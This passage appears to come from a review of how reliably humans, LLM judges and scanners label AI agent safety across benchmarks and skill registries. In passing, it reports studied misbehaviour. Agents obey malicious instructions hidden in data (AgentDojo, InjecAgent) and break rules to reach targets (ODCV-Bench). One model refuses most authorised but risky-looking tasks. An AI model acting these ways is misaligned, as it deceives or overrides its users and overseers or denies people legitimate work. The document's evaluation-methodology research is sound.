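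Annotators in JudiBench agreed better on the boundary between the two middle labels, "warn" and "review", than on the four labels overall. "Warn" means helping with a caution, while "review" means holding back until someone has checked a missing fact. Annotators agreed on this boundary between proceeding and stopping 91.0% of the time (kappa 0.82). If the two labels are as common in the full data as in the test set, where they make up about 24% of the labels, confusion between them accounts for only about one disagreement in seven. Most of the rest must involve "allow" or "refuse". JudiBench defines the middle labels by different conditions (a known hazard and an unverified fact), which may be why people could tell them apart. A dual-use tier defined only as something between benign and risky gives annotators no such conditions to check.

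### When annotators disagree by more than one step

Annotators in AgentBoundary gave the same tool-risk score in 91.5% of comparisons. Counting scores one step apart as agreement raises this figure only to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements are gaps of two or three steps on a four-point scale. A trajectory passes if its score is at least 2, so every gap of that size means one annotator passed the trajectory and the other failed it. Annotators therefore gave opposite verdicts in at least 8.3% of comparisons.

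The disagreement may come partly from the form, on which annotators rate how risky the tool calls were but a high score means low risk. An annotator who misread the scale would give a 0 where a colleague gave a 3. Annotators may also have disagreed about whether a dangerous call had succeeded, since only successful calls count. A table of the paired scores would help to separate these explanations.

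Whether 91.5% raw agreement is good depends on how many trajectories the annotators failed. Kappa for the pass/fail verdict would be about 0.78 if they failed 25%, 0.53 if they failed 10%, and only 0.12 if they failed 5%. In the main benchmark results, which an automated judge scored, the median system passed the safety check on 96% of tasks, though three of the 17 systems passed only about 73%. If the annotated sample resembled the median system's results, the high raw agreement would be very weak evidence that people can identify dangerous trajectories.

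Annotators agreed far less about whether an agent was helpful than about whether its tool calls were dangerous. Exact agreement on helpfulness was 49.6%, and agreement within one step was 68.2%, so annotators gave opposite verdicts in at least 31.8% of comparisons. This matters for safety research because AgentBoundary uses helpfulness scores to detect agents that refuse legitimate work. GPT-5.5, for example, completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, according to the automated judge.

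### How procedure raises the figures

The highest agreement in the table comes from LPS-Bench, where two annotators gave the same label to 210 of 216 trajectories (97%). If they called trajectories safe about as often as the automated evaluator did, kappa would be roughly 0.94. But their task was narrower than judging risk in general, because every case came with its own written criterion. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with the office credentials and the card used last time. To meet the criterion, the agent must notice several specific ambiguities before it tries to book. Without that criterion, one annotator might reasonably think the agent should just follow the instruction, and another might object only to the use of a saved card. The 97% agreement is evidence that people can apply a clear criterion consistently, but not that they would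 have written the same one.

PhoneSafety directly tests how much such rules matter. Its annotators followed a protocol that states what an agent may do without asking the user again. Tang and colleagues also rescored the same stored outputs from five models, on about 200 of the moments, using reference labels from a different, "minimal" protocol.

| Model | Unsafe under the strict protocol | Unsafe under the minimal protocol |
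|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 31.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 14.5% | 42.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 25.5% | 37.5% |

The average unsafe rate rose from 13% to 36%, and Seed replaced Kimi as the least safe model. Two annotators using different protocols would therefore disagree about a large share of the actions, even if each applied their protocol perfectly. The kappa of 0.78 measures agreement only among people who have accepted the same rules.

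The annotators who checked that AgentBoundary's tasks were safe or unsafe as intended had an even bigger hint, because the form showed them the names of the task types, such as "easy-benign" and "covert-malicious". Four people reviewed each of 100 task families and agreed in 99.5% of comparisons, but with those names visible, one would expect near-perfect agreement even if the tasks were unclear.

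Showing people an existing label has a similar effect. Five members of the ATBench team audited all 1,000 trajectories, with two reviewers checking each one and its labels, and changed only five safe/unsafe verdicts. The more detailed labels show why this shouldn't be read as 99.5% agreement. The audit changed 13% of the labels for what the agent did wrong, but three other people who labelled 50 trajectories independently differed from the final labels 33% of the time. For the type of harm, the audit changed 7% of the labels and the independent labellers differed on 15%. Reviewers probably let a debatable label stand if they can see a case for it, even if they might not have chosen it themselves. Li, Luo and colleagues describe the audit as a correction pass rather than an agreement study.

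Agreement with the final labels can overstate how often annotators agree with one another. On what the agent did wrong, the three annotators matched the final labels 70%, 60% and 72% of the time, an average of 67%. If they had made their errors independently and rarely chosen the same wrong category, any two of them would have agreed only about 45% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a trajectory that confuses one annotator tends to confuse the others. For the other two questions, the same calculation gives about 72% agreement between annotators, compared with 84.7% agreement with the final labels.

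Dropping difficult items had a fairly small effect on agreement in Shang and colleagues' study. They removed eight of the 251 items they had sampled because the scenario was ambiguous or several labels were defensible. Seven of the eight came from the action-type question. If all three annotators had disagreed on each of those seven, raw agreement on that question would have been 72% instead of 78%. They removed nothing from the safe/unsafe question, so the removals did not affect its 88.9% agreement. They also kept the original labels after settling disputes, which many teams don't do.

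More selection happens before anyone measures agreement. In one stage of building PhoneSafety, reviewers who could see the initial label confirmed 384 of 477 candidate moments, rejected 59 and skipped 34. Experts reviewing LPS-Bench sent cases back for revision until the criteria properly captured the safety violation. These steps make the benchmarks better tests of models, but they also remove some of the cases on which people would have disagreed. 3R-Bench is stricter and keeps only requests with unanimous labels.

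The way alpha is calculated can also inflate it. AURA-Eval reports an overall alpha of 0.742, above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, but the separate alphas for its three questions average 0.67, almost exactly the minimum. The overall figure is higher because it pools 12 labels from three unrelated questions. Its estimate of chance disagreement therefore includes mismatches that could never happen, such as one annotator answering "refusal" and another "unsafe" to the same question, and a higher estimate of chance disagreement raises alpha. The separate alphas are the better measure, and Shang and colleagues base their main claims on the two questions with the highest agreement.

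### What a fair estimate would require

To measure how well people agree about what its agents do on a normal day, a company would need to start with a random sample of logged actions, most of which would be dull. AURA-Eval's alpha implies that annotators gave one label to roughly a third of the actions in its sample and the other to two thirds, a far more even split than real logs would have. Under the University of York's model of how rarity lowers kappa, annotators as accurate as AURA-Eval's would score only about 0.12 if one action in 100 were unsafe.

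That is probably too pessimistic. Opening a calendar is much easier to judge than a test case designed to be risky, so annotators would make fewer mistakes on the safe majority of actions. The benchmark data can't show how many fewer, so the error rate would have to be measured on real logs.

A purely random sample would be wasteful, though. If one action in 100 is unsafe, 1,000 labelled actions will include about ten unsafe ones, too few to measure agreement on the unsafe label precisely. A better design would label every action that a crude filter flags as suspicious, plus a random share of the others, and then weight the results to match the proportions in the logs. AURA-Eval partly does this by deliberately sampling both actions on which its automated judges were unanimous and actions on which they split. PhoneSafety compares ordinary and borderline cases for the same reason, but its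 40 borderline items are too few. Their kappa of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.91, so borderline cases could be much harder for people to label than ordinary ones, or no harder.

The labelling should also meet Krippendorff's conditions for testing reproducibility, and the annotators should not have an answer key for individual cases. Actions with several defensible labels should still be counted, perhaps with a flag, because deployed agents will keep producing them. It would help to have annotators label some actions twice, first from the log alone and then with facts such as whether the system's owner had approved a test. If agreement rose sharply the second time, missing information would be the main cause of disagreement.

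None of the benchmarks in the table does all of this. They also don't cover social-media posts, so their figures can't replace the one missing from *Behind the Prompt*.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Safety benchmarks may disagree about which models are safe even if annotators agree perfectly within each one, because each benchmark defines unsafe behaviour differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks, 28 of which score behaviour by fixed rules, and tests 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to reach a performance target. Here are the scores for six of the models, where higher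 means less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li, Fung and colleagues used Kendall's W to compare how four benchmarks rank models. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they conclude that there is no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike.

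The AgentDojo column makes this hard to accept as it stands. According to it, hidden instructions hijacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time, yet the same three models resisted every such attack in InjecAgent. It also ranks Grok 4.20 as the safest model, although Grok did worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. The scores are calculated as one minus a "security" value. If that value counts successful attacks instead of failed ones, the whole column is reversed. Different attacks could explain some of the conflict, but a reversal seems more likely.

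The result depends largely on the direction of this one column. For the 11 models with all four scores, W (corrected for ties) is 0.19 with the published numbers as printed and 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed. The higher value would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.01). Reversing AgentDojo would also change the strongest correlation between any two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53. Much of the new agreement would come from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the 11 on every benchmark. Without Grok, W is 0.48 across the three benchmarks that still separate the models, and with only ten models that could easily be chance (p is about 0.17).

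Two of the benchmarks also provide little information about how the models rank. Ten of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent. On AgentHarm, eight of the 11 models with a score failed between two and six of 50 tasks, so a few different outcomes could change most of the ranking. Low agreement between rankings like these may reflect noise as much as different ideas of risk.

Some contrasts are too large to be noise, and they don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on AgentHarm, but Gemini broke rules to reach its targets almost four times as often. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest model to hijack in InjecAgent but had the second-best score on ODCV-Bench. For models like these, which one ranks as safer depends on the kind of unsafe behaviour the benchmark counts.

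## Whether language models can replace human labellers

Human labels are too slow and expensive for most large agent benchmarks. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents through 25,728 simulated episodes, and people labelled 160 of them. The main result, that the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes, is based on language models' verdicts, so its value depends on whether those verdicts are as good as a person's.

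### From rubric to verdict

An LLM judge needs an item to label (such as a request, a chat response or an agent's trajectory), a rubric that serves as its codebook, and a set of permitted answers. If the answer is a score instead of a label, someone also has to choose a cutoff above which the score counts as unsafe. Changing any of these can change the label, even if the agent's behaviour and the judging model stay the same.

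*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* includes a typical rubric for trajectories. In this 2026 prompt, a judge assesses whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised, then separately whether it did anything unsafe in itself, and combines the two in one score. Under the rubric, a user's permission does not excuse unsafe behaviour, and harmless read-only steps should not count as risky just because harm is conceivable. A team that treated authorisation as decisive would write a different rubric and get different labels from the same model.

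A language model judge's labels can agree with its own labels from an earlier run, with other judges' labels, or with people's labels. High agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

### Asking the same judge again

Developers can reduce a model's randomness by setting its "temperature" to zero, but its verdicts may still vary. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model acting as judge at temperature zero compared 50 pairs of chat answers ten times each. Its verdict never changed for 40 pairs. Two runs on the same pair differed 6.4% of the time across all 50 pairs, and about a third of the time across the other ten. The overall winner never changed, so this noise matters more for individual labels than for totals. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs can reduce the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a majority vote needs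 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports alphas between 0.84 and 0.99 for repeated runs of 15 judges. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest, 0.99 on one of the two test sets, but it changed its verdict on 19% of that set's items when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

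A judge that labels one trajectory at a time avoids answer-order bias, but its verdicts can still depend on how its rubric is worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four small judges on agent trajectories. They reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and had three annotators certify that the versions were equivalent. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same wording was rerun. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

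In Weng and colleagues' data, the change of policy moved far more verdicts than the meaningless changes did, and moved them in the expected direction. This suggests that the judges respond more strongly to meaningful changes, although the team concludes that they respond to both kinds with comparable strength. The wide range between judges is more worrying. Human labellers had judged the trajectories in one of the source datasets under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the team drew half its sample from the cases where those labels differed. If the policy test used the same mix, people would have changed about half their labels, so some judges probably reacted too little and others too much. The larger model GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra changes from rewording, which suggests that better models may be less sensitive to it.

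### Agreement with people on agent trajectories

Jia and colleagues built episodes in which a simulated user pressures an agent for up to four turns while the agent works with simulated tools. In one episode, the agent closes a building permit although the records show a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The main judge, GPT-5.4, received the full record of each episode and criteria written for that scenario, then labelled the whole episode safe or unsafe.

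Four annotators, all students with a background in AI, worked in two pairs to check 160 trajectories. Both members of a pair labelled each trajectory independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.

| Comparison | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 128 of 160 | 80.0% |
| Judge with individual annotators | 250 of 320 | 78.1% |
| Judge with the shared label, where the annotators agreed | 109 of 128 | 85.2% |

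The last two rows contain the same information. When two annotators disagree about a yes/no label, the judge must match exactly one of them, so it gets 32 matches on the 32 disputed trajectories whatever it answers. The other 218 matches come from the 109 trajectories on which it agreed with both annotators. The rise from 78.1% to 85.2% therefore doesn't show that the judge did better on easy cases. It contradicted both annotators on 19 trajectories, about one in eight, which is a more useful number.

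GPT-5.4 did about as well at judging as another student annotator would have. With three people and two labels, either all three pairs of people agree or only one pair does. If each pair agrees on 80% of trajectories, all three people must agree on 70%. A third person would then match the other two on 70 of every 80 trajectories where those two agree, or 87.5%. That would be 112 of the 128 trajectories, against GPT-5.4's 109 (85.2%), a difference that could easily be chance.

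The same calculation gives a similar result for chat responses in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 items, and the judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time. These figures imply that the judge matched 73 of the 80 labels on which annotators agreed, and that a third person would have matched about 75.

Matching a typical annotator is a modest achievement when annotators often disagree. If safe and unsafe labels were about equally common in the sample of 160, kappa between the human annotators would be about 0.60, below the 0.75 to 0.8 typical of agent benchmarks whose annotators had detailed rules. ForesightSafety-SAGE is still informative about which agents are safest and least safe, because their rates of unsafe behaviour ranged from under 10% to over 80%. It is much weaker evidence of how the five models near 50% rank.

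In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%), but reviewers inspected the disagreements case by case before finalising the figure. As with the ATBench audit, that percentage therefore isn't comparable with one from independent labels.

### Whether a judge can beat human agreement

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Two people's mistakes both lower the agreement between them, while a judge that makes no mistakes disagrees with a person only when that person is wrong. In the sample of 160 trajectories, however, no judge could have matched individual annotators more than 90% of the time, because the annotators disagreed on 32 trajectories and any label would have contradicted one of them. Even a perfect judge would therefore have failed a requirement of 95% agreement with individual annotators.

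Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, test whether an LLM can replace one member of a panel of human labellers. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, swap one human label per item for the LLM's, and calculate it again. The LLM passes if they can be confident that the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than a set margin, 10% by default. If the human panel had an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's would have to stay above 0.56. In simulations, about 100 items were often enough.

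The test does not justify replacing human labellers in general. Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues used the best of five prompting techniques for each. Choosing the best technique after seeing the results probably added a few passes by chance. The results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of label is poor evidence about another. In many of the passing cases, the LLM raised the panel's agreement, which could mean that it was more accurate than a typical annotator or that it had the same biases as most of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the test, warns that researchers could also get a pass by choosing weak annotators for comparison.

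Showing that a judge is more accurate than people requires a reference standard that doesn't come from people's opinions. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) created one for agents in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They edited transcripts to break or satisfy a rubric, and people checked the edits. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations, and three other judges caught 14 each. Of 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 correctly and the others judged 15 each correctly. The samples are too small to rank the judges, and nobody measured how people would do. A larger test that included human labellers could show whether a judge outperforms them, although planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

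### How far judges agree with one another

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven automated judges label about 563,000 chat responses as harmful or safe. Agreement among all seven (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.232. Agreement between pairs of judges (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.033, barely above chance, to 0.668.

The judges in the worst pair both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but used different rubrics and output formats. The best pair ran on models from two companies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions therefore seem to have mattered more than the model. If a team replaces one judge with another from a different company but keeps the rubric, the test may be weaker than the team expects.

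Jeon and colleagues kept only the responses that either no judge or at least five of the seven judges had called harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. The higher kappa reflects the filtering more than the judges' reliability. If all seven judges voted and no more than half the remaining responses were harmful, the filter would guarantee a kappa of at least 0.48, even if only five judges had called each harmful response harmful. The filtered labels may still be cleaner for training a classifier.

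Agreement also depends on the question. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* gave six judges the same responses and asked six yes/no questions about each. One group of responses dealt with automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other with violence, crime and similar topics. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English versions.

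| Question about the response | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges gave matching answers on the safety of advice 74% of the time, but this was no better than chance given how common the "safe" label was. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not advise in regulated fields. The rubric lists such advice, where bad guidance could do harm, as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku may have followed the instructions most closely even though the other judges would have outvoted it.

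The same study asked the six judges to sort the users' queries into benign, dual-use and malicious, and defined dual-use queries as those with unclear intent. On roughly 300 queries about advice and decisions, the dual-use share ranged from 14% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% with Gemma 3 27B. The benign share ranged from 13% with Gemma to 81% with Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher could therefore report that dual-use requests are a small minority or a majority, depending on which model applied the same prompt.

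### Rare harms and the choice of cutoff

Rare harms inflate raw agreement between automated judges, as they do between people. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to 1,040 responses to harmful requests. All eight judged that the attack had failed in 918 cases and succeeded in 10, so they were unanimous on 89%. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks, so keeping only the unanimous cases would discard about four-fifths of the successes. The human labels came from one member of the research team, so they reflect one person's considered view of harm, not what people in general would say.

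Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. An evaluator that checks only for refusals counts an obviously absurd fake news story as a success, while one that requires a plausible harmful consequence doesn't. Other disagreements were errors. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 responses from one model that the annotator did not count, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Partly as a result, the classifier rated that model the more vulnerable of two (7.7% against 3.5%), while another classifier rated it the less vulnerable (1.9% against 4.4%). The annotator found little difference between them.

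The choice of cutoff alone can greatly change the measured success rate. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. If a study used those two cutoffs to create three tiers, the middle tier would hold 3.3% of the responses, more than twice as many as the top tier. For a judge using a 0–10 scale, the rate varied only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because the judge scored almost every response near 0 or 10. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cutoff along with the judge's prompt and model version.

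LLM judges also seem to agree with people less often on finer scales. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an LLM judge matched five unanimous annotators 93% of the time when it gave a yes/no answer, but 63% when it used a multi-point scale.

### Errors under new conditions

A team may validate an automated judge on one set of responses and then use it on responses from other models or about other topics. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this kind of reuse with human labels for 6,642 chat responses, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%).

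Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy varied with the topic, the model that wrote the response and the method used to elicit it. For plain harmful requests, one judge labelled 45% of one model's responses correctly and 58% of another's. A single accuracy figure from a validation set can't correct for errors that vary in this way. If a judge is wrong more often about one model than another, its labels can even reverse the two models' ranking.

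The "coin flip" in the title applies only to a sample that left out every response the first judge had cleared, including the plain refusals that most judges would get right. Many of the remaining responses mislead at least one automated judge and probably mislead others. The human labels also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a stricter definition of harm would be scored as wrong on some responses even when it applied its own rubric correctly.

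The study is stronger evidence against treating agreement among judges as proof. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. A majority vote removes errors that judges make independently, but not those they share. For agent trajectories, Jia and colleagues report that agreement among their four LLM judges was mostly above 85%, higher than among their human annotators. The judges could have agreed more because they were more careful, because they made the same errors, or because they had each scenario's full criteria while the annotators had only a short statement of the safety boundary.

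### What carries over from chat to agents

Most of this evidence comes from judges reading chat text that a model wrote to a user. This includes the kappa of 0.232, the six safety questions, the effect of the cutoff and the errors under new conditions. The evidence on agent trajectories comes from ForesightSafety-SAGE, the policy-rewording test and the small set of edited transcripts.

LLM judges, like human annotators, may find agents easier to label because actions leave a record. Jia and colleagues also used a simple program to check whether an agent had called a tool that the scenario listed as unsafe. Its results matched each LLM judge's verdicts about 81% to 85% of the time. Such a check could replace much of the judging for actions a team can list in advance.

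Agent trajectories are long, and ordinary logs often omit what the user had permitted. The criteria in ForesightSafety-SAGE supplied this information for every scenario, so the fairly high agreement among its judges may not extend to an agent's normal work. The low figures from chat also don't prove that judges of agents will fail.

### A middle tier built from disagreement

Jeon and colleagues discarded responses when their judges disagreed. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, instead used such disagreements to create a middle category. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that label chat prompts and responses safe, controversial or unsafe. Under the written policy, content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. Few training examples had that label, so the team produced more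 in four steps.

1. They divided the training data, labelled safe or unsafe, into two halves.
2. On each half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other loose.
3. They used the models trained on one half to label the other half.
4. They marked an item as controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed, and otherwise kept the label on which they agreed.

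A larger Qwen model then helped correct errors in the labels. Users of the finished system can treat controversial items as unsafe ("strict mode") or as safe ("loose mode").

The mode that scores better varies across established benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

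| Benchmark of English prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The report's average of 90.0 uses the better-scoring mode on each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the average falls below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. Someone moderating real traffic would have to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. Still, the large differences in score between modes support the team's reason for adding a middle label, which is that a two-label system has to adopt one benchmark's threshold and does badly on benchmarks with a different one.

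Building the tier from disagreement means nobody has to define "controversial" precisely enough for annotators to apply it. The items it catches are those whose label would change under a slightly different threshold, so they are sensible ones to send to a person for review.

But this kind of disagreement is narrower than the disagreement in the written definition. The strict and loose models came from the same family and learned from the same labels, so a conflict between them shows that an item is close to that family's boundary between safe and unsafe. It doesn't show that two communities or companies would disagree about the item. If both models make the same mistake, the item goes into the wrong tier with high confidence. The size of the middle tier also depends on how far apart the team chooses to set the two models during training, so it isn't determined by the content alone.

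Defining dual-use by what the content could be used for gives different results from the Qwen method. Under that definition, a port scanner would stay in the middle tier even if every labeller agreed about it, whereas the Qwen method would label it safe if the strict and loose models both accepted it. A tasteless joke could be controversial without being useful for anything.

A definition of dual-use based on possible uses is better for claims about which capabilities are spreading, although it is harder to apply because it needs a threshold, as it did in biosecurity. If the dual-use tier instead consists of whatever two models disagree about, retraining either model can move capabilities in or out of it, and the tier may appear to grow even if agents' behaviour has not changed.

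## Automated risk labels in skill and tool registries

A skill registry is a public catalogue, like an app store, where authors publish skills and users find and install them. In 2026 these catalogues grew too fast for people to check every entry. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents, grew from about 33,400 skills in March to 65,200 in June, and 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). For most skills, an automated verdict is probably the only safety review a user will see.

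ClawHub labels skills clean, suspicious or malicious. Three scanners examine each skill. VirusTotal checks the bundled files against about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses. A static-analysis program searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether the skill's instructions and declared capabilities could give an agent too much power. ClawScan, an LLM judge, then uses these results and information about the skill's origin to issue the verdict. It ran on GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the 67,453 skills in a snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026.

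| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The middle tier, "suspicious", is more than 120 times the size of the top tier. The reported share of "unsafe" skills could therefore be 38.1% or 0.3%, depending on whether it includes the suspicious tier.

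### How rarely the scanners agree

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three. Kappa was 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, 0.054 for VirusTotal and static analysis, and 0.082 for static analysis and SkillSpector.

The lowest of these can be worked out from the published counts.

| | SkillSpector flagged | SkillSpector did not flag | Total |
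|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flagged | 3,286 | 1,939 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal did not flag | 29,570 | 32,658 | 62,228 |
| Total | 32,856 | 34,597 | 67,453 |

VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills and neither flagged 32,658, so they agreed on 35,944 skills, or 53.3%. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of skills and SkillSpector flagged 48.71%, so they would agree on 51.1% by chance (0.0775 × 0.4871 + 0.9225 × 0.5129 = 0.511). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.533 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.045.

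SkillSpector and VirusTotal could not have reached a high kappa because SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, kappa would have been only 0.16. Unequal counts don't explain the low agreement between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) and could have reached a kappa of 0.91. They had only 586 flagged skills in common, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

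### Whether the scanners look for different things

Koc and colleagues argue that low overlap between the scanners is expected rather than a fault, because each inspects a different part of a skill. Antivirus engines recognise malicious code, while SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and poorly disclosed behaviour. The verdicts fit this account, since VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious ones.

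The most serious problem with this evidence is that ClawScan read the scanners' results before it issued its verdicts. If ClawScan gives VirusTotal detections a lot of weight in its verdicts, most of the skills it labels malicious will have one, however good VirusTotal is. ClawScan did not simply copy VirusTotal, though, because it labelled as clean 35% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged.

VirusTotal and static analysis both examine a skill's bundled files, and Koc and colleagues place them at the same layer, yet they hardly agree. This may be because VirusTotal looks for known malware and static analysis looks for risky patterns. If so, the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as a risk, not in which part of the skill each scanner reads.

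The third problem is that SkillSpector flagged 33% of clean skills but only 7% of malicious ones. Even a scanner that ignored malware should not flag malicious skills so much less often than clean ones. Missing results may partly explain the gap. Koc and colleagues count a missing result as no flag, and SkillSpector returned neither "clean" nor "suspicious" for 1,247 skills. These could include many of the 192 malicious skills it did not flag.

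Xiong and Zhang provide a better test because they compared scanners with human labels. In June 2026 they found 61,990 ClawHub skills with results from VirusTotal, static analysis and an LLM-based scanner. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%), and all three flagged 446. The LLM-based scanner may not be SkillSpector, since it flagged about 22,900 skills and SkillSpector had flagged 32,856 three weeks earlier.

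Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from a pool of 276 for human labelling. Two annotators with experience in software security independently labelled all 180, using a shared codebook and without seeing the scanners' results. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed to flag 69 skills and leave 111 unflagged. In the calculations, each skill is weighted by the number of pool skills it represents.

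| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Share of flags the annotators upheld (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |

The annotators would also have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had, or about 37 of 154.

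The published rates suggest that VirusTotal and static analysis catch few problems that the LLM-based scanner misses, which is evidence against the three scanners covering different risks. The rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills should have been flagged. The LLM-based scanner caught about 65 of these, and the three scanners combined caught about 70. Adding VirusTotal and static analysis therefore raised sensitivity only from 61% to 65%, and it added about 25 flags, of which about 20 were false alarms. A skill flagged only by those two scanners was no more likely to be a real problem than a skill with no flags, though this comparison probably rests on fewer than 20 labelled skills and is only a rough guide.

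The defence could still hold for malware. At ClawHub's rate of malicious verdicts, a pool of 276 skills would contain about one malicious skill, which is too few to test whether VirusTotal catches malware that the other scanners miss. The annotators were also labelling a broader category than malware. Under their codebook, they were to flag any definite concern that warranted human review, including risks to privacy or money, but not to flag a skill merely for having a sensitive capability.

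The rates are also a poor guide to the whole registry because they come from a small pool of older, unchanged skills. Xiong and Zhang kept a skill only if its current files exactly matched an archive frozen on 20 March, which left 0.4% of the skills that all three scanners had covered. This excluded every skill published or updated after that date, including more than half of the June listings.

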